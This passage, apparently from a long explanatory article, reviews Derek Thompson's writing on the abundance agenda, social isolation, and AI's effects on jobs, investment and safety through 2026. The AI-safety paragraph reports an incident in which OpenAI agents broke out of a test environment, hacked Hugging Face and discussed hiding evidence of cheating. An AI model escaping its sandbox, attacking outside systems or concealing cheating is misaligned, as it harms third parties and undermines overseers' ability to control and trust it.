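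Both sides could cite the midterm elections of November 2026. Shortly before the vote, *Abundance Already Shaped the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026), in an advocacy group's newsletter, listed dozens of Democrats who had campaigned on building housing, producing energy or cutting red tape. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, was campaigning for ballot measures to speed up housing. But Johnson counts generously, including an ad about oil and gas jobs in Texas. Jared Abbott wrote in Jacobin that Democrats in swing seats had mostly run on economic populism (*Anti-Billionaire Rhetoric Isn't Enough*, 2026). Many candidates probably combined populism with abundance policies.

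Democrats won the national House vote by a historic margin, about 13 points according to Thompson's *The Trump Decade Is Over* (2026). Christian Britschgi, who supports much of the abundance agenda on policy grounds, concluded in Reason's *Death of the abundance agenda?* (2026) that the party evidently didn't need it to win. He pointed out that voters had rejected several ballot measures in the spirit of the agenda even though the cost of living was among their main concerns. Those rejections are better evidence than the landslide, because people were voting on the policies themselves, while a landslide against an unpopular president is weak evidence about any particular message. Britschgi thinks restrictive rules survive because they have supporters and because the benefits of repealing them arrive too slowly to decide an election.

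### The objections

Critics on the left have mostly objected that the book is about the wrong problem. Senator Bernie Sanders said some regulations should go, but that excessive regulation "is not the fundamental problem facing America." He thinks the fundamental problem is inequality and the power of billionaires. Dan Geldon, a former adviser to Senator Elizabeth Warren, told Axios that supporters of abundance ignore the red tape that corporations defend for their own benefit (*"Abundance" movement sparks Dems' identity fight for 2028*, 2025). Zephyr Teachout, a law professor who campaigns against monopolies, said the proposed reforms were vague enough to justify Ronald Reagan-style deregulation.

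This criticism concerns substance as well as tone, because removing a rule may raise profits without increasing supply if a few companies control the market. If income is very unequal, new supply may also go to whoever can pay most. Another critic argued in The Nation (2025) that wealthy donors were promoting abundance to push aside complaints about corporate power, though he thought Democrats could combine the two approaches in a "populist abundance."

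Klein replied that he had worried the book would be "too agreeable to generate much debate," and that he had meant it as a criticism of how Democrats govern particular states. Savage, a left-wing writer who reported this reply, didn't accept it, and said that others in the movement, including Thompson, had been open about wanting to weaken the left. Klein has also argued that homeowners, public agencies and environmental organizations often have the power to block things, just as corporations do. Klein and Thompson's answer on Reagan is that they want the government to build more itself. In Slow Boring's *Talking Abundance with Ezra Klein*, Matthew Yglesias called the book "strikingly left-wing" for this reason.

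Thompson's best reply concerns housing. He told Publishers Weekly that the federal government doesn't force San Francisco to restrict building or Houston to allow it. Large corporations operate in both cities, so corporate power can't easily explain why one builds so much more than the other. In July 2025 he also examined a claim that a few big builders had made Dallas unaffordable, and reported that researchers the critics had cited didn't share the critics' interpretation of their work.

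Geldon's complaint is not quite fair to Thompson, who in the 2022 essay blamed the American Medical Association for the shortage of doctors and the fossil-fuel industry for some of the rules against clean energy. The point about redistribution is harder to answer. Thompson wrote in the essay that a richer country would share its winnings, but *Abundance* includes much less on how it would do so. He seemed to recognize the gap in his farewell to The Atlantic, where he listed redistribution among the subjects he still wanted to cover.

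Environmentalists have a different complaint, about growth and consumption. Degrowth is the view that rich countries should deliberately produce and consume less, because endless growth will exceed what the planet can bear. In Resilience's *Rejecting the rejection of degrowth* (2026), Mike Packard objected that Klein and Thompson dismiss degrowth in about two pages without engaging its ideas. He wrote that they assume the limits to growth are artificial. Jensen argued in *A Different "Abundance Agenda"* that if renewable energy merely supports present levels of consumption, it can only slow ecological destruction.

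Klein and Thompson's case against degrowth is mainly political. Klein told Thompson that a politics of sacrifice would fail, while cheap clean energy might work. Thompson had written in 2022 that Americans won't support cutting emissions if they expect it to make their lives worse, and that the price of solar power had fallen by 90 percent in a decade. They are probably right about voters, but a limit can be real even if it is unpopular, so Packard and Jensen could accept everything they say about elections without giving up their own argument. The stronger reply is that the United States and much of Europe have cut carbon emissions while their economies grew. This holds for carbon, though the cuts have so far been too slow, but it is less reassuring about land, minerals and wildlife. Santiago (2026) rejects both camps in *Outgrowing Degrowth* and argues that advances in renewable energy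 and farming could allow plenty within ecological limits.

### "The Anti-Social Century"

Brink Lindsey, writing for the Niskanen Center, a think tank sympathetic to abundance, cites a friend's call for an "anti-abundance agenda" against junk food and addictive media. Two months before the book came out, Thompson had made a related argument in *The Anti-Social Century* (2025), the cover story of The Atlantic's February issue. He wrote that Americans were spending less time with other people than at any time since reliable records began in 1965.

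Face-to-face socializing fell by more than 20 percent between 2003 and 2023, according to a government survey in which people record how they spend a day. Among unmarried men and people under 25 it fell by more than 35 percent. The sociologist Patrick Sharkey calculated that adults spent 99 more minutes a day at home in 2022 than in 2003. Remote work explains only part of this, because people were also shopping, eating, worshipping and watching films at home more often. Thompson noticed the change at a Mexican restaurant near his North Carolina house, where the bar was closed to customers and covered with takeout bags.

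Thompson distinguished solitude from loneliness, a feeling that normally pushes people to seek company. He found little evidence that loneliness was rising outside the young, but he worried that people were spending more time alone and didn't seem to mind. He cited a Gallup finding that the share of Americans who had felt lonely for much of the previous day fell by about a third from 2021 to 2023. This is weak evidence because 2021 was a pandemic year, but a review of older surveys also found that talk of a loneliness epidemic was exaggerated. The distinction often gets lost, as in the description of a later Big Think video, *Inside The Anti-Social Century*, which calls the present "the loneliest era in American history." Thompson's article doesn't show that.

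Thompson blamed technology above all. Cars let people live farther apart. Between 1965 and 1995 the typical adult gained six hours of leisure a week and spent nearly all of it watching television. Smartphones then occupied the time that was left. He also blamed governments for building fewer libraries, pools and other places to meet.

Thompson argued that people who choose to be alone misjudge what will make them happy. The psychologist Nick Epley asked train commuters in Chicago to predict how they would feel if they talked to a stranger, and most expected to prefer a quiet ride. When his team assigned some passengers to talk and others to keep to themselves, the talkers enjoyed the trip more. The experiment supports a causal claim, but only about a single train ride. For the longer term, Thompson cited the economist Enghin Atalay, who found that a five-percentage-point increase in the share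 of time spent alone was associated with about the same drop in life satisfaction as a 10 percent lower income. That is only a correlation, and it may arise because unhappy people withdraw from others.

Thompson thought the damage extended to politics. The researcher Marc Dunkelman told him that families and online groups remain close, but that people no longer know their neighbors, with whom they used to learn to disagree politely. Thompson also expected AI companions to make things worse. A companion that never criticizes or has a bad day might suit people who want to feel liked without the trouble of friendship. Users of Character.ai, the most popular companion service, were already spending an average of 93 minutes a day with it.

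These worries complicate the abundance agenda, because growth produced many of the comforts that keep people indoors. New houses are much larger than they were in 1973, nearly all have air-conditioning, and their owners can watch almost anything at home. When he left The Atlantic, Thompson wrote that he wasn't sure a world with better medicine and faster planes "but fewer relationships and more solitude" was worth building. The two projects overlap, since cities have to build pools and libraries too. But building more of them won't make people use them. To encourage that, he looked to shared habits, such as weekly dinners, and to bans on phones in schools.

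He has continued to write about the subject in his newsletter. In "The Death of Partying in the U.S.A." (2025), he reported that Americans aged 15 to 24 spent about 70 percent less time hosting or attending parties than that age group did in 2003.

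## Independent writing and the coverage of AI, 2025 to 2026

Thompson left The Atlantic's staff amicably in June 2025. In his farewell note, he said he wanted to write for himself. The success of *Abundance*, which began as a single angry essay, had strengthened his belief that people sometimes make the deepest impression with things they write for themselves. He also applied the book's advice about risky science to his own career and decided it was time to take a risk.

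Thompson's move to independent writing was not very risky, since he already had a bestseller, a podcast and a continuing role at The Atlantic as a contributing writer. The newsletter Status counted him among several well-known journalists, including Jim Acosta and Chuck Todd, who had recently left large news organizations to work independently, most of them on Substack. Substack's chief executive said that more than 50 people were earning at least $1 million a year there, though most writers earned far less. Thompson has since added a column at The Argument, which his former Atlantic colleague Jerusalem Demsas founded in August 2025.

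Thompson planned to cover the abundance agenda, the frontier of science and technology, and the decline of social life. Free subscribers would get a weekly essay, which he called "front-porch journalism." Paying subscribers would also get "back-patio journalism," meaning more personal and less finished thoughts. His list of technologies included AI, weight-loss drugs, clean energy and biotech, but within months AI had become one of his main subjects.

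In *The Doomsday Scenario for AI and Jobs*, Thompson (2026) worried that East Coast journalists might think him a "mindless AI booster," while AI builders in San Francisco had yelled at him, somewhat playfully, for suggesting that AI might be a bubble. He thought people were confusing four separate questions, namely whether AI is useful, whether it can think, whether it is a bubble, and whether it is good or bad for us. Someone can consistently believe that AI does valuable work and that its investors will lose their money, as he did for much of 2025.

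### AI and young workers

Shortly before he left The Atlantic, Thompson returned to the subject of his 2015 cover story, machines replacing workers. His April 2025 article *Something Alarming Is Happening to the Job Market* began with Federal Reserve Bank of New York data showing that unemployment among recent college graduates had reached 5.8 percent, which was unusually high.

He offered three explanations and thought each might be partly true. The first was that the job market for young people had never fully recovered from the pandemic, or even from the 2008 recession, and that higher interest rates had then hit technology companies especially hard. The second was that a degree no longer brought the advantage it once did, since the gap in lifetime earnings between college and high-school graduates had stopped widening around 2010. The third was AI. David Deming, a Harvard economist, told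 him that new graduates in white-collar firms read, summarize and write reports, which generative AI does well.

Young graduates normally have lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, but that spring their relative position was the worst in at least four decades. Thompson wrote that one would expect this if companies were replacing graduates with machines, though he doubted that they were. Productivity wasn't surging, and companies had told the New York Fed that AI was barely affecting their hiring. Graduates' relative position can also worsen when workers without degrees are doing well, as his second explanation implied.

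Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Several analysts then found almost no sign of AI's effects in the government's employment data, and Thompson decided they were right.

He began to change his mind again in August, when he interviewed two of the economists behind a new Stanford study. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen had used monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, a payroll company. The records include plenty of 22-year-old programmers, a group too small in government surveys for economists to learn much about. The economists rated occupations by how many of their tasks AI could do, then tracked employment in each by age.

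Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 13 percent in the most AI-exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, relative to the least exposed ones, with no such decline among older workers. The economists compared jobs within the same company, so a shock to the whole company, such as higher interest rates, couldn't easily explain the difference. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to do a task for them, and didn't appear where people mainly used it to learn or get feedback. Brynjolfsson suggested that AI learns from written material, which overlaps with what students learn in class, while experienced workers rely more on unwritten knowledge.

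In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Thompson concluded that the study was "the single most compelling evidence" that AI was already affecting young workers. His headline went further than the study, which Brynjolfsson told him was not a causal test because nobody had assigned AI to some companies and withheld it from others. Thompson also introduced the 13 percent figure as a simple fall in employment, but it was a relative decline, and part of such a decline can come from growth in the comparison group.

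In October he examined a popular chart that seemed to show job openings collapsing after the launch of ChatGPT while the stock market soared. He pointed out that openings had peaked in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates, eight months before ChatGPT came out. They had fallen least in the information sector, which employs many programmers, and most in manufacturing, construction and energy extraction. Thompson (2025) argued in *Is This the New ‘Scariest Chart in the World’?* that interest rates, tariffs and immigration policy mattered more than AI. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, which concerns a small part of the workforce. But the information sector's openings were less reassuring than he made them sound. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The job market is healing for everyone—except in the office* that by May 2026 the sector had been losing jobs every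 month for more than a year, as had finance.

The doomsday essay of February 2026 was mostly a conversation with Josh Tyrangiel, who had written an Atlantic cover story on AI and work. Thompson based his case for calm on history. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, but half of American households didn't have one until the 1940s. Tyrangiel, who made most of the case for alarm, said AI might spread much faster than electricity did because it can help companies install more AI. He was more worried about investors, who were pressing executives to show results. The quickest way to show results is to cut jobs, even if the software isn't ready to replace the workers.

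In April, Thompson (2026) summed up his views over the past year as yes, no, yes and no in *The Job Market for Young People Is Brutal*. His guest, the Atlantic writer Rogé Karma, described a "Big Freeze" in which companies were neither firing nor hiring many people. Thompson compared it to a full hotel, which is comfortable for the guests but no use to anyone outside.

In August 2026, the Stanford economists reported in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) that employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations was now 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less-exposed peers. They had switched to a simpler measure that doesn't adjust for what is happening at each company, so this figure should be compared with 15 percent a year earlier, not 13. Since November 2022, employment had fallen by about 11 percent in the more exposed group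 and grown by about 10 percent in the less exposed group, so roughly half of the gap comes from that growth. Companies were hiring fewer young people for the exposed jobs, not dismissing more of them. The economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

They also acknowledged that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that national surveys show a smaller gap. In a summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, they added that estimates adjusted for each company's overall hiring, like the original 13 percent, had become more sensitive to the choice of method.

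Deming, whose remark had supported the AI explanation in Thompson's first article, now considers remote work the more likely cause of the fall in junior hiring. He told NPR that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT and that beginners are harder to train from a distance (Gaines (2026), in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*). A New York Fed analysis also found that remote work explained more than AI did. The Stanford economists reply that the gap they found remains when they control for remote work and that it kept widening through mid-2026.

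Other evidence against AI as the cause is less direct. Gaines also described a study of more than 21,000 companies in which the heaviest spenders on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent over two years, though companies that buy a lot of AI may be growing anyway. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that unemployment had risen about as much among young people without degrees, whose jobs are much less exposed to AI, as among young graduates. That makes AI an unlikely explanation for the weak youth job market in general, but an average over all graduates could easily hide a fall in employment in a few occupations.

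The unemployment rate that first alarmed Thompson has barely moved, even though AI has become far more capable. It was 5.7 percent in June 2026, compared with 4.1 percent for all workers. According to the Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened*, the class of 2026 was graduating into a better hiring market than the class of 2025. The evidence supports a narrow version of his August 2025 conclusion: companies have become slower to hire beginners in occupations where AI can take over tasks, probably in part because of AI.

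### The AI bubble

Thompson's views on AI investment have changed almost as often. On October 2, 2025, he predicted in *This Is How the AI Bubble Will Pop* (Thompson, 2025) that AI would "rise first, crash second, and eventually change the world," like the railroads and the broadband networks of the 1990s. Technology companies were on course to spend about $400 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than the whole Apollo program, which cost about $300 billion in today's money. American consumers were spending only $12 billion a year on AI services.

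That last comparison exaggerated the problem because it left out what businesses pay. Two weeks later Thompson used a better estimate from the investor and writer Azeem Azhar, who put total AI revenue for 2025 at about $60 billion. Spending was still six or seven times revenue. The ratio had been about four for telecom companies in the dot-com boom and two for American railroads in the 1870s, and both booms ended in crashes.

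The financing also worried him. Some companies were paying for data centers through separate legal entities, which kept the cost off their own books. They also spread the cost of chips over about five years, which made current profits look larger, though many analysts expected the chips to be replaced in two or three. And the chipmaker Nvidia was investing in its own customers. That November, in *Six reasons to think there’s an AI bubble*, Thompson and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee compared these investments to a lemonade sale. If Tim lends Derek $10 to buy Tim's lemonade, it isn't clear that Tim has earned anything unless Derek likes it enough to keep buying. They thought the worry about how long chips last was easy to exaggerate, since cloud companies were still renting out a chip that Nvidia first sold in 2020.

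By then Thompson had already argued the other side in *Why AI Is Not a Bubble* (2025). He was troubled that everyone seemed to agree AI was a bubble. Jeff Bezos and the chairman of OpenAI had both called it one, yet investors kept buying and companies kept building. Thompson wondered whether such a strong consensus was a sign that everyone was wrong. That is a reasonable question, but people often recognize a bubble long before it bursts. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned about "irrational exuberance" in 1996, more than three years before the dot-com crash.

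Thompson changed his mind about an AI bubble in March 2026, this time with evidence about revenue. He had been relying on the economist Carlota Perez, who found that investors in a major new technology tend to build too much before customers arrive. But in late 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released new agents, AI systems that can work through long projects on their own. Anthropic's revenue then doubled in two months, and OpenAI was reportedly adding $1 billion in annualized revenue every week. Forecasts of AI spending in 2026 had risen above $700 billion, but revenue was growing at a historic rate too. He wrote that he had been "very certain" of a bubble, which is stronger than the doubts he published in October.

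The title of that article, *Yes, AI Is a Bubble. There Is No Question*, comes from Thompson's guest, the investor Paul Kedrosky, whom he had asked to persuade him again. Kedrosky said railroads were a very good idea, but that companies still abandoned roughly half the track they had built at the peak. Lenders and builders can each act sensibly while together they build too much. Kedrosky also suspected the new revenue was a "sugar high" that would fade once most software engineers had adopted the agents.

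Stock prices in early 2026 didn't settle the argument. The biggest technology companies, which had led the market in 2024 and 2025, started the year badly, and shares in several software companies fell sharply. But the fall in software shares is poor evidence of a bubble, because investors may have sold out of fear that the new agents worked too well. Stripe, which processes payments for thousands of businesses, reported that AI companies were increasing their revenue faster than any earlier generation of companies it had seen.

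Revenue had grown much faster than Thompson expected in October. It will need to keep growing for several more years to repay the spending, and a few strong months do not rule out Kedrosky's suspicion.

### Normal technology and self-improvement

In February 2026 the firm Citrini Research published an imaginary account of 2028, in which powerful AI causes a deep recession. The next day investors sold shares in many of the companies it mentioned, and IBM had its worst day since 2000. Thompson (2026) wrote in *Nobody Knows Anything* that this showed how little anyone knew. The title comes from the screenwriter William Goldman's remark about Hollywood's inability to predict hits. After talking with lab executives, economists and investors, Thompson concluded that the labs don't know exactly what they are building and economists don't know how to model it, so people fill the gap with stories.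 He still wished more people would take the possibility of calamity seriously.

In May he framed the uncertainty as one question, whether AI is normal. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, had argued in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI resembles electricity, cars and the internet and will change society at the pace of human institutions. On this view, important technologies bring bubbles, lost jobs and an early period of poor safety, and societies eventually adapt. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, called the essay one of the best pieces of writing on AI and thought it fit much of the evidence. More than three years after ChatGPT's release, economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising for radiologists, whom many had expected AI to replace.

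Thompson then asked what would follow if that view was wrong. The rival view depends on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human help. Each new model would be better at building the next, so progress could become very fast. Thompson contrasted this with cars, which changed the world but didn't turn themselves into fighter jets. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 percent chance of reaching RSI by 2028. Thompson wrote that the first country to get there might gain a lasting advantage in wealth and power.

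The calm economic figures Thompson listed can't settle this argument, because people who expect RSI are predicting a sudden change that hasn't happened yet. Evidence from inside the laboratories would better show whether AI is taking over the work of building new models, but the people who can see that evidence have money at stake in the answer.

Thompson wrote about those people on September 10, 2026, in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*. He began with an incident in which OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. The agents had exchanged tens of thousands of messages, some about how to hide evidence of cheating. He then compared them with their makers, who also write a great deal and don't always act on it. Amodei had repeatedly urged a global pause in AI development. In July he and more than 1,000 others, including senior researchers at OpenAI,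 had signed an open letter warning that AI development could outrun people's ability to control it. Thompson wrote that most of them then went back to work and built more powerful AI.

He imagined intelligent beings in the distant future reading all these warnings. They would have to conclude that the humans who wrote them were delusional and "misaligned" (researchers' term for AI that doesn't do what people want), because those humans believed they had no choice but to build something they feared.

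The comparison is funny, but it makes the labs' behavior look more irrational than it may be. A company can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone, because it expects its rivals to carry on. Amodei called for a global pause, so continuing to build in the meantime doesn't strictly contradict him. That reasoning is a poor excuse if every lab uses it, and it is convenient for companies that profit from continuing. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, acknowledged in *The AI safety vibe shift* (2026) that critics could reasonably accuse the companies of using their warnings as marketing or to shape regulation in their favor. He thought people should take the warnings seriously anyway.

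As Thompson was finishing the first part of his essay, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned over his fears about AI and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives." The post received more than 100 million views within a day, by Thompson's account, and dozens of politicians called for new safety rules. Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Their agreement shows that the fear is sincere and reaches senior staff, but not how likely the danger is.

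In November Thompson and Lee published a guide for Thanksgiving arguments, *How to Sound Like an Expert in the 5 Biggest AI Debates*. They wrote a case for each side on chip sales to China, recursive self-improvement (RSI), the bubble, cyberattacks and jobs, so none of the cases necessarily represents Thompson's own opinion. Lee's newsletter ran a version titled *The five most important debates in AI right now*, which lists four conditions in the case for imminent RSI. AI would have to keep writing better code every few months, move from narrow tasks to open-ended ones, and take over more of engineers' work without a loss of quality. Researchers at the labs would also have to judge its work better than that of the best human programmers, and outside evaluators would have to agree. These conditions are useful to check, but they mostly concern programming, and a laboratory also needs someone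 to decide which experiments are worth running.

The debate over chips illustrates Thompson's claim in May that many policy disputes are really about whether AI is normal. Selling advanced chips to China looks reckless if the country with the most powerful model will gain a decisive lead. The guide's case for selling them is that, if AI is more like electricity, the United States should want the whole world to build on American technology.
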